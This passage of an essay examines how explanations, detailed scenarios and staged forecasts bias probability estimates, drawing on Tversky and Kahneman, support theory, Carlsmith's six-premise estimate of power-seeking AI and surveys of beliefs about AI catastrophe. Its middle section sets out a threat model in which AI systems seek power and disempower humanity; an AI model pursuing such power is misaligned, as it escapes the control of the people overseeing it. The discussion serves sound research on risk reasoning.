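They should also use many questions, because the sum on any one question can differ from 1 even if nobody makes a mistake. If both groups have the 90% and 60% success rates from the worked example, and H starts at 20%, the expected sum is about 0.97 when H is true and 1.01 when it is false. A sum of 1.15 would be far outside that range.

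A sum of exactly 1 doesn't prove good reasoning either. If writing about AI at all frightened everyone into giving catastrophe a 30% chance, the groups would answer 30% and 70%, and the test would not detect the effect of their fear.

### Could an expected rise be rational?

In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that people can sometimes rationally expect to become more confident. In his main example, Haley sees a few letters and some blanks, and has seven seconds to decide whether they can be completed to make an English word. A fair coin toss determined the answer, with heads meaning that they can. If she finds a word, she knows the answer. If she doesn't, she can't be sure what to think, because there may be no word or she may have missed an obvious one.

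Suppose there is no word half the time, a word she finds a quarter of the time, and a word she misses a quarter of the time. On the standard view, finding nothing should leave her at 1/3, and her expected later probability is

$$\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac34 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac12,$$

the same as before she looked. Dorst thinks that when there is a word and she misses it, she should be more confident than that, because the letters look like part of a word even though she can't be certain that they do. If 2/3 is the right answer in that case, the average becomes

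$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 \times \tfrac23 + \tfrac14 \times 1 \approx 0.58.$$

Dorst then ran an experiment that comes close to the two-group test, although nobody explained anything. Half of the participants could find a word only if a coin had landed heads, and the other half only if it had landed tails. After four searches, each with a different coin, the first half put the probability of heads at 57.7% on average. The second half put it at 36.3%, which means 63.7% for tails. The first group's figure for heads and the second group's figure for tails add up to about 121%. The groups' estimates diverged less when they drew marbles from urns, where it was clear how much a draw should change their minds.

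This matters for explanation experiments because a failed attempt at explanation is also hard to interpret. There may be no good explanation, or there may be one the person didn't think of. In Dorst's model, two groups like these would have a sum of about 1.17 even if everyone were rational.

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, defends the standard view. Before she looks, Haley can say how likely each combination is, such as there being a word that she misses, and can include how word-like the letters seem to her. Those probabilities determine how confident she should be after each observation, and on average that confidence must equal her starting confidence. According to the reply, people who expect a shift have inconsistent beliefs or are making approximation errors, which is understandable but not rational.

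That seems right for a person who can list the possible observations in advance, though few people could do so before explaining something complicated. But the test is useful whichever side is right. Fair coins land heads about half the time, so an average of 57.7% over many searches is too high and an average of 36.3% is too low. A sum well above 1 over many questions shows that people's answers are inaccurate on average, even if Dorst is right that each person responded reasonably to what they found.

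### Is a good explanation evidence?

The test also doesn't depend on what makes an explanation good, or on whether its quality is evidence that it is true. Philosophers disagree about the second point. Peter Lipton and others have defended inference to the best explanation, the idea that we should believe the hypothesis that would best explain the facts. If cheese disappears overnight and there is a small hole in the wall, we infer a mouse. People do seem to reason like this. Tešić and Hahn cite a 2015 study by Igor Douven and Jonah Schupbach in which people judged a hypothesis more likely the better it explained the evidence.

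The philosophers William Roche and Elliott Sober deny that explanatory quality adds anything. In Roche and Sober's notation, O is an observation and EXPL is the statement that H would explain O if both were true. Their claim is that

$$\Pr(H \mid O \text{ and } EXPL) = \Pr(H \mid O).$$

In their main example, we know that someone has lung cancer and how common smoking is among people with lung cancer, so we can estimate how likely this person is to have smoked. In their view, learning that smoking would *explain* the cancer shouldn't change the estimate.

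Climenhaga (2017) replies in *How Explanation Guides Confirmation* that we can apply the statistics to the next patient only if the link between smoking and cancer isn't a coincidence. Learning that smoking causes cancer rules out coincidence, so it should change the estimate. Roche and Sober have answered this in *Is explanatoriness a guide to confirmation?*, and Lange (2023) argues in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation* that explanatory considerations matter even in Roche and Sober's own example.

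The sum test holds whether or not explanatory quality is evidence. If it is, finding a good explanation should raise confidence and failing to find one should lower it, with an expected change of zero. If it isn't, neither should change confidence. The test would fail only under a rule that gives well-explained hypotheses a bonus beyond what ordinary probability theory allows. Douven has defended such a rule, and Climenhaga argues that it leads to incoherent probabilities.

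Inference to the best explanation can't do much to justify the participants' higher estimates in the Peace Corps experiment. It supports a hypothesis because the hypothesis would explain something we already know, as the mouse explains the missing cheese. A future contribution to the Peace Corps wouldn't explain anything in the patient's history. The participants used his history to explain the contribution, so to defend their estimates, they would have to argue that such an explanation is harder to write for something a patient will never do than for something he will.

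## Studies of detailed scenarios and staged forecasts

In the Peace Corps experiment, everyone judged the same plain event, whether or not they had explained it. Accounts of AI catastrophe or AI safety are usually detailed stories, and the details also affect people's estimates.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, describe an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of them were professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The averages were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. (These are geometric means, which keep a few very high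 answers from dominating the average.)

Those two figures can't both be right. Every future that contains an invasion and a suspension also contains a suspension, so

$$P(\text{invasion and suspension}) \le P(\text{suspension}).$$

Under the conjunction rule, two events together can't be more likely than either one alone, however closely they are connected. Students broke this rule when they gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, but a 3.1% chance to an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood.

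### Detail with and without an explanation

Breaking the conjunction rule differs from the explanation effect, and either can occur without the other. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. The combination seemed more likely because feminism fits Linda's description, even though it doesn't explain why anyone would work in a bank. In the Peace Corps experiment, the explanation effect occurred even though nobody added a detail to the event that people were judging.

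In the Poland question, the added detail is also an explanation, since an invasion is a good reason to break off relations. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a cause tends to raise probability estimates when the cause explains the outcome well, seems fairly likely in itself, and isn't something people would have thought of anyway. They suggest that a rise in oil prices made less difference to the estimated probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption (0.22% without the price rise and 0.36% with it) because anyone who imagines such a fall probably thinks of high prices unprompted.

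This makes the forecasters' answers harder to interpret. Nobody read about the invasion and then estimated the chance of a suspension for any reason. If those who read about it would have put that chance at 0.6%, their estimate of 0.47% for an invasion and a suspension could have been consistent. The difference between the groups would then have come from the explanation effect, because reading about Poland had made them think of a route to a suspension that the other group overlooked. If they would have said 0.14%, like the other group, they would have been contradicting themselves.

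The experiment shows that at least one group was wrong, but not whether the group with the scenario guessed too high or the group without it guessed too low. A third group could have settled this by reading the scenario and then judging only the suspension. Tversky and Kahneman allow for this uncertainty by calling a difference between groups a conjunction *error* and keeping "fallacy" for people who compare the two events directly and still get the order wrong.

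### Did people misread the questions?

The main objection is that participants understood the questions differently from the researchers. Someone who sees "bank teller" beside "bank teller and active feminist" might take the shorter phrase to mean a bank teller who *isn't* a feminist. On that reading, it is reasonable to judge the longer one more probable.

The forecasters can't have made that comparison. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, points out that each group saw only one statement, so nobody had a reason to read the shorter one as "suspension but no invasion". Some forecasters may still have pictured a suspension with no apparent cause. But that wasn't the question, and leaving out the likely causes of an event is a mistake in judging how likely it is.

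Tversky and Kahneman reworded the short statement about Linda to make clear that the bank teller might or might not be a feminist, but 57% of 75 students still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. They also asked 93 people about a Wimbledon final with Björn Borg, who had just won his fifth title, and 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set and win the match than to lose the first set. A separate group of 56 students then marked which sequences of sets fitted each description. Nearly all of them included matches that Borg went on to win under "lose the first set", as the researchers intended.

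People might also hear "an invasion and a suspension" as "a suspension, *if* there is an invasion", which could easily be more likely than a suspension alone. Tversky and Kahneman tested for this kind of misreading by asking students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second question, and their average answer to it was 45%. Other students, asked what percentage of men over 55 had had a heart attack, gave an average answer of 59%. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that the students who gave the higher figure for the second question weren't simply answering this other question. The averages do show that not all of them were, but a mixture of students who misread the question and students who made a real error could also produce an average of 45%.

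Students broke the rule less often when the researchers asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. Only 25% did so, and the figure fell to 11% when students first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, a blog post on a 1996 dispute, describes the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that questions about frequencies make many such biases disappear. His argument is largely right for the heart attack question. Asking about frequencies is less help to someone judging a scenario about AI, who has no 100 cases to count and usually sees the detailed version without the plain one beside it.

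### Why listing the parts raises the total

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a more general account of these results. (Koehler is the psychologist who proposed that people temporarily assume a focal hypothesis is true.) In this theory, people judge *descriptions* of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has a degree of support, s(A), which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems when people think about it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

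$$P(A \text{ rather than } B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}.$$

Suppose a commuter wonders whether the train will be late. "Late" has a support of 2 and "on time" has a support of 6, so the commuter puts the chance of a late train at 2/8, or 25%. Now a friend asks about the chance that the train will be late because of a signal fault, a missing driver or anything else. The signal fault gets a support of 1, the missing driver gets 1, and "anything else" gets 1.5. The total is 3.5, and the judged chance rises to

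$$\frac{3.5}{3.5+6} \approx 37\%.$$

The event is the same as before, because a train that is late for any reason, listed or not, is a late train. But the list reminded the commuter of causes that the word "late" had not brought to mind. Listing ways for the train to be on time would have had the opposite effect. If that raised the support for "on time" from 6 to 8, the chance of a late train would fall to 20%.

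Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein had found something similar in 1978. *Fault Trees* tested diagrams that sort the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. The researchers asked people why a car might fail to start. Some people saw a full diagram, while others saw one with several major branches removed and a final branch for "all other problems". The second group should have moved the probability of the missing causes to that final branch, but they barely noticed that anything was missing and moved far too little. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. Splitting a branch in two also made people judge the problems on it more likely in total, as support theory would later predict.

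A reader who checks a list of ways a safeguard could fail may therefore be too reassured when each item has an answer, because they hardly think of failures that aren't listed. Someone who reads a long list of ways AI could cause a catastrophe may instead become too worried if the possibility that nothing goes badly wrong remains a single vague item.

Experts are vulnerable to this too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political psychologist Philip Tetlock described exercises in which specialists worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada. The specialists came to see many of the possible futures as more likely, until their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Support theory can explain how this happens. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and each has a support of 1 when a person thinks about it in detail,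 while the other three, lumped together as "something else", have a support of only 2. The person then gives each outcome in turn a probability of 1/(1 + 2), or about 33%, and the four probabilities add up to about 133%.

Tetlock found that experts who drew on many different ideas inflated their probabilities more than experts who relied on one big theory. This complicates the usual advice to imagine more possibilities. In the baseball experiment, having people explain how a plausible rival could win brought their estimates for the Expos back down, but they estimated only the Expos' chances. A person who imagines every outcome vividly and judges each one separately may overestimate them all. Scaling the probabilities down until they add up to 1 makes them consistent, but the probability of an outcome with an especially good story may still be too high.

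When there are only two possible outcomes, support theory predicts that the probabilities people give them will add up to exactly 1. If so, merely naming an outcome wouldn't push the sum in the two-group test above 1, whereas Koriat and colleagues' proposal implies that it would. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that some pairs of estimates added up to more than 1 and others to less, which doesn't fit either view neatly. This is another reason for the two-group test to include people who have explained nothing.

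### Multiplying too many stages

The obvious remedy for a persuasive story is to lower its estimated probability for each detail it adds. *Burdensome Details*, an essay by Yudkowsky, advises readers to take each detail separately and ask how anyone knows it. The essay argues that the forecasters who read about Poland should have cut their estimates by a factor of at least four. Their estimates were about 3.4 times as high as those of the group that judged the suspension alone, so dividing them by four would have put the detailed scenario just below the suspension. If an invasion was only one of several likely causes of a suspension, they should have cut further.

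A careful reader might go on to split a prediction into stages, estimate each one and multiply. This can go wrong in the other direction. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the Alignment Forum website, sets out Yudkowsky's criticism of a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for president, and gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each. Six stages at 50% give

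$$0.5^6 \approx 1.6\%,$$

which Silver rounded to 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

The 2% may still have been a sensible forecast in 2015, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The entry concedes this, and aims its criticism at the 50% for the later stages. A candidate who has survived four rounds is probably much stronger than anybody thought at the start. The correct calculation for a chain of events uses the chance of each stage *given that the earlier ones have happened*:

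$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A \text{ and } B).$$

Even someone who knows this formula may raise the later probabilities too little because they don't imagine the earlier successes vividly enough.

People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities, and the resulting error compounds over many stages. If a plan has ten steps, and each has a 95% chance of working once the earlier ones have, the plan has about a 60% chance of success. A cautious person who gives each step 80% will conclude that the plan has an 11% chance. The entry warns that readers who know about the conjunction fallacy may find such arguments especially persuasive, presumably because multiplying the probabilities seems to avoid the fallacy.

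Leaving out other ways the outcome could happen has the same effect. If a traveller can reach an island by ferry or by plane, the chance that the ferry runs, has space and arrives on time is lower than the total chance of reaching the island.

People who don't do a calculation usually err the other way. Tversky and Kahneman cite earlier research in which people generally overestimated the chance that several things would all happen. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016), a blog post, suggests that Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain why people don't multiply the probabilities in a chain of independent events. Perhaps this is because the events in everyday chains are seldom independent. A builder who finishes the foundations on time will probably finish the walls on time too, so people used to such chains may not expect the combined probability to fall much.

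*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing alternatives creates a similar problem. Suppose there are ten independent ways for something to go wrong, each with a 1% chance. The chance that at least one happens is about 10%. Someone who gives each a 5% chance, because that sounds modest, will arrive at about 40%. A writer can therefore make the same event seem unlikely by listing everything it requires, or likely by listing everything that could cause it, while using only probabilities that look reasonable.

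### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known staged estimate of the risk from AI. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) estimates how likely it is that, by 2070, AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith divided this scenario into six premises and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

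| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
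| Some systems in use seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to about 5%. The probabilities are one person's judgements from April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Carlsmith called them unstable. When he used low and high probabilities for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

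In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. Modest increases in the individual probabilities are enough to double it. As an illustration, if the first five rise to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% and the sixth stays the same, the product is 10.4%. Carlsmith didn't publish a new set of probabilities with the update. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. That statement has no 2070 deadline and isn't limited to the six premises, so it doesn't show how far the original estimate has moved.

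Carlsmith anticipated most of the objections to multiplying the probabilities of successive stages. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises, as the formula requires, but he conceded that it is hard to fully imagine those premises being true. To judge the fifth premise, for instance, a reader has to picture a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite every warning and precaution. Catastrophes can also happen without all six premises being true, so Carlsmith called the result a lower bound and said he would probably add a percentage point or two.

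Carlsmith also tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. This is a weak check, because he chose the new numbers to be consistent with the old ones and admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of six premises.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Nate Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that number "much too low". *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* traces part of the disagreement to the structure of their arguments. Carlsmith lists conditions that must all hold for a catastrophe to occur, while Soares describes several conditions that could each cause one on their own.

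Suppose somebody thinks that five things must go right for humanity to keep control of AI, and gives each a 90% chance if the earlier ones go right. The chance that all five go right is 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of losing control. The same person might also find each of Carlsmith's numbers reasonable and arrive at 5%. At least one of those calculations must be wrong or incomplete, but the person will notice the contradiction only if they break down both the catastrophe and the safe outcome.

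Leaving the question whole doesn't solve the problem either. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that this can hide how many things a claim requires. His reply is a good one, because the forecasters in Istanbul didn't multiply any probabilities and at least one group of them still went wrong.

Staged estimates are also subject to the explanation effect. Carlsmith wrote at length about how each premise could come true, which may have raised his probability for each one. Multiplying six probabilities, however, may have pushed the total too low, and nobody knows which influence was larger. He had related doubts himself, because the whole picture seemed to him "a very specific way things could go" and most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI.

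### One story among many

Every detail in a story makes that story less likely, or at best no more likely. It says very little about the general outcome. If we could list every way a catastrophe might happen, so that no two stories on the list could both come true, then

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{story 1}) + P(\text{story 2}) + P(\text{story 3}) + \dots$$

Forty stories with a 0.2% chance each would make a catastrophe 8% likely, while three would make it 0.6% likely. A reader who has studied one story closely, and correctly judged it 0.2% likely, can't tell from that how many others there are.

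A month-by-month scenario such as AI 2027 is very unlikely to happen exactly as written, but that is a weak objection to it. Finding the scenario gripping also doesn't make it a good guide to the total probability of catastrophe. The same applies to an engineer's story in which a particular attack gets past one filter and is then caught by a monitor. That exact sequence will probably never happen, but the system could stay safe in many other ways, or fail in ways the story leaves out.

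Tversky and Kahneman argue that when people think in scenarios, they favour an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as the success of a careful plan, over an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. This could make a safety mechanism look too reliable. It could also make a catastrophe look too likely when the catastrophe is the outcome that follows from a series of likely steps.

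An objection to one step matters more when many scenarios share that step. If a scenario has a Chinese company stealing an American model in a particular month, ruling out the theft leaves nearly every other route to catastrophe open. If AI systems never develop aims of their own, a large share of those routes would be closed. Carlsmith treated his premises as steps of this shared kind, and wrote that he would be much less worried if even one proved false.

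## Experiments and surveys on beliefs about AI

No published study seems to have measured the explanation effect directly by randomly assigning people to explain how AI could cause a catastrophe, or why it won't, and comparing their estimates with those of people who explained neither. Researchers have given people arguments about AI to read or hear, rather than asking them to write their own, and then asked for their views. In Davies's experiments, people held on to a discredited belief less when they had been given an explanation for it than when they had written one themselves.

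The arguments also include facts. A reader whose estimate rises may have learned something, found a story easy to picture, or given the answer the researcher seemed to want. These studies can still measure the total change in people's views, and a few can rule out one or two of these causes.

### One short argument

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a blog post from a research group that studies the future of AI, describes an informal poll of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI is to wipe out humanity or take away much of its power. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the likelihood again.

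In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points, which is small compared with the estimates themselves (mean 24%, median 11%). The rise may also be due to chance. In a group of 500, those percentages mean that about 100 people raised their estimate and 75 lowered it. If the two directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 7% of the time.

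Some of the changes in people's estimates were surely accidental. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Other answers are hard to explain. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for being compelling and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

One of the eleven arguments was a control. The poll introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Participants found it the third most compelling, but it ranked ninth at raising estimates, ahead of two of the real arguments.

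The music argument is the most useful part of the poll because it gives no reason to expect extinction. If it raised estimates about as much as some real arguments did, the reasons in those arguments can't have had much effect. Reading the introduction or answering the same question twice may have been enough to raise estimates. But each argument had only about 45 readers, of whom perhaps 16 changed their answer, so another sample could easily produce a different ranking. Readers could also have supplied the missing reasons themselves. Someone who reads that AI will take over music may go on to think about what else it will take over, and nobody asked participants what they were thinking while they read.

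The argument from expert opinion did worst. It gave no mechanism, only the fact that experts take the danger seriously, so its failure might suggest that people need to hear *how* something could happen. Another possible explanation is that it gave 5% as an example of what experts believe. A commenter on the post pointed out that this was lower than many participants' own estimates, so those participants may have lowered theirs towards it.

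In the first round of the poll, by contrast, each argument came with a list of counterarguments, and three times as many people lowered their estimate as raised it (21 against 7, while 12 did not change it). When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. A split as uneven as 21 to 7 would happen by chance only about once in 80 times, so people probably responded to something in the text. However, the two versions went to different people in different rounds, not to randomly assigned groups.

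The counterarguments are the closest thing in this research to a test of reassuring explanations, and they seem to have had at least as much effect as the alarming ones. In the baseball experiment, a second explanation returned people's estimates to about the control group's level. Here, a few lines of reassurance lowered people's estimates below where they had started, even though many said the alarming argument was fairly compelling. Perhaps the counterarguments were better, or had more influence because people read them last. Someone who has never considered the question may also start with a high number because the question makes them think of danger, then lower it once they see that the matter is disputed.

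The poll therefore separates real reasons from an irrelevant text, at least roughly. It can't say anything about explaining, since participants only read.

### A public event at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a larger shift in an audience that spent an hour hearing the case. Nate Soares, who had called Carlsmith's 5% much too low, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In March 2026 he spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes, arguing that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, such as that models trained on human writing may be better placed to understand human values. The audience asked questions for another 13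 minutes.

About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered a survey both before and after. They chose from seven ranges to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average estimate, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it.

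People who knew less about the subject moved further:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One further person had heard nothing about the subject before.)

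There was no control group, but the event very probably caused most of the shift, since 89 people would be unlikely to change their answers this much after an hour on another subject. A control group could have shown which part of the event caused the shift. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a talk on extinction may feel some pressure to report a higher number, even in an anonymous poll. Polling a second audience that heard the same facts from a speaker who argued for no conclusion, or that heard a speaker argue that the danger is small, would have helped to measure that pressure.

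The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with a frightening title, and more than half of them already put the risk at 40% or higher. Kestin and Soares compare this with a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median answer to a similar question was 5%. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If the unconvinced were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the real shift was smaller than 6 points. One of the two people who designed and reported the study was also the speaker, whose book makes the same case. That is a good reason for someone else to repeat the study, though it doesn't invalidate the numbers.

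The differences by familiarity fit several accounts. Newcomers had more to learn, and they had explained the danger to themselves fewer times, so a first explanation could affect them more. The experts may have moved little because they had already absorbed the arguments, or because they could see what was wrong with them. The differences are also hard to interpret because the survey asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just heard a surprising argument may have rated themselves as less familiar, and people who were unimpressed may have rated themselves as more familiar.

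People's average rating of their confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 5. The share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. Newcomers gained the most (0.80 points), and people whose estimates rose tended to become surer of them. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and not just become confused.

People in this study probably meant what they said, but so did the students in the firefighter study, who had learned nothing about firefighters. We would expect greater confidence whether people had heard good evidence or only a story that made sense. This study can't separate the two, because everyone in it heard the facts and the mechanism together from the same speaker.

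### Are the people who know the arguments more worried?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many of them knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. Those who knew least were the least concerned about a catastrophe. The arguments may persuade people who learn them, but this correlation doesn't establish that.

Learning the arguments for AI catastrophe may make people more worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to study the subject, and people who thought the idea silly would have stopped reading early. Even if learning the arguments did cause the worry, a survey can't separate the effect of the arguments' quality from the effect of years spent explaining them to other people.

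The Harvard audience doesn't show the same pattern. Before the event, people who had heard a great deal about the danger gave estimates much like those of people who had heard only a little. This may be because newcomers who aren't worried are unlikely to attend such events.

### Four essays and a month's wait

A randomised experiment from 2016 gives a better idea of how reading affects beliefs. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, describes how about 3,000 of the blog's readers each read one of five essays, depending on the last digit of their birth date. Four essays argued that AI is dangerous, and the fifth was a placebo about whether we live in a computer simulation. People don't choose their birthdays, so this was nearly as good as assigning the essays at random.

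The main question, which Alexander had picked in advance, was how concerned people were about AI risk on a scale from 1 to 10. Concern rose by an average of 0.5 points, and people who read one of the four AI essays were reliably more concerned than people who read the placebo. The four essays did not reliably differ in their effect. A month later, about two thirds of the effect remained.

The follow-up lasted a month, compared with a week in the experiments on discredited beliefs, so it provides longer-term evidence that an argument about AI can have a lasting effect. But nobody had discredited these essays, so the effect may have lasted only because readers remembered what they had learned. Over a third of the people who took the first survey also didn't take the second, leaving 2,347 of 3,627.

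Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument. After reading an essay, people gave higher ratings to the chance that human-level AI would become superintelligent within a year (4.8 to 5.2), that a superintelligent AI would turn hostile (6.4 to 6.8), and that it would defeat humans if it did (6.8 to 7.1). But their ratings didn't clearly depend on which steps their essay had focused on. If people were weighing each reason separately, an essay about hostile goals should have had its largest effect on the hostility rating. Alexander suggests that people who became more worried in general may have raised their ratings for every step. That would suggest that something besides the reasons affected their ratings, but he found the data too noisy to be sure, and arguments for one step can also support another.

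Unlike in the Harvard audience, people who knew only a little about the subject didn't shift their views reliably more than the rest (0.8 points against 0.5). Nearly all participants had at least heard of the debate, because the blog regularly covered it.

That is also why one commenter doubted the result. People could easily tell which essays were meant to worry them, and the commenter wondered whether the experiment would have worked for somebody its participants liked less. Alexander had tried to limit polite answers by asking only half of the participants for their views beforehand, so that the others had no earlier number to raise. Both halves gave similar answers, which shows that an earlier answer made no difference but doesn't rule out politeness. Every AI essay also combined facts with a mechanism, so the placebo shows that reading about AI mattered, but not which feature of the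 essays did.

### Headlines and stories

If a bare claim changed people's beliefs as much as a full mechanism did, explaining the mechanism would add little. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) comes close to testing a bare claim. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

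People who read the existential headlines rated AI as more capable of causing that kind of harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses. So a few headlines, with little room for a step-by-step account, can raise people's ratings slightly. Hoes and Gilardi later thought their capability question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so the increase isn't a clean measure of probability.

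Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause present harms by 0.18 points, although they didn't mention those harms. The headlines may have made people think worse of AI in general, but the increase was smaller and no longer reliable in the third experiment.

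Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms, as something that "thinks" and "decides", changes what people believe about it. They found little or no immediate effect. To check that their method could detect a change, they had 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. These readers came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith that testing can make it safe.

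Surprisingly, their views on whether humans might lose control of AI didn't clearly change after they read the packet. They also didn't become more inclined to think that AI would replace doctors and teachers, so they weren't simply giving gloomier answers to everything. But the questions about control and about testing were different before and after reading, and everyone got them in the same order, so the questions could explain some of the change or lack of change. Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its wording. Substance here includes both evidence and explanation, and the packet contained plenty of both.

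Stories do seem to affect how concerned people are about AI. In one experiment, researchers gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about a harm from AI, such as a deepfake, biased facial recognition or a chatbot's bad advice. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Both versions raised concern, but the ones about a victim raised it more, and readers rated them as more vivid. The most effective story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, the only harm in the set that hadn't happened.

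Statistics are better evidence of how common a harm is than one person's story, so readers weren't responding only to evidence. This agrees with Craig Anderson's finding that beliefs based on case histories survived a debriefing better than beliefs based on statistics. But the researchers measured concern, which can reasonably grow even if the reader's estimate of the probability stays the same. A parent who reads about one child's accident may take more care on the stairs without thinking that accidents are more common. Both versions told people about a harm without asking them to explain it, so the study shows an effect of vividness rather than of explanation.

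In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. They work in campaigning and studied what would get people to act, not what people believe. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that a catastrophe story, even a vivid one, would persuade most listeners.

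People may not respond much to a change in a claim's details either. UC Merced describes a survey by its professor Anil Menon in which people read that experts expected AI to threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those who read that the threat was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was decades away. All three groups read the same reasons, so the survey didn't test whether changing the mechanism would affect people's responses.

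### Explanations that make people trust an AI system

There is much less research on reassuring accounts. Hoes and Gilardi's positive headlines, like the favourable articles other researchers have used, were about AI's benefits. A promise that AI will improve medicine doesn't explain why it will stay under control. No experiment seems to have explained a safety mechanism to people, such as defence in depth, and measured how much safer they then thought the system was.

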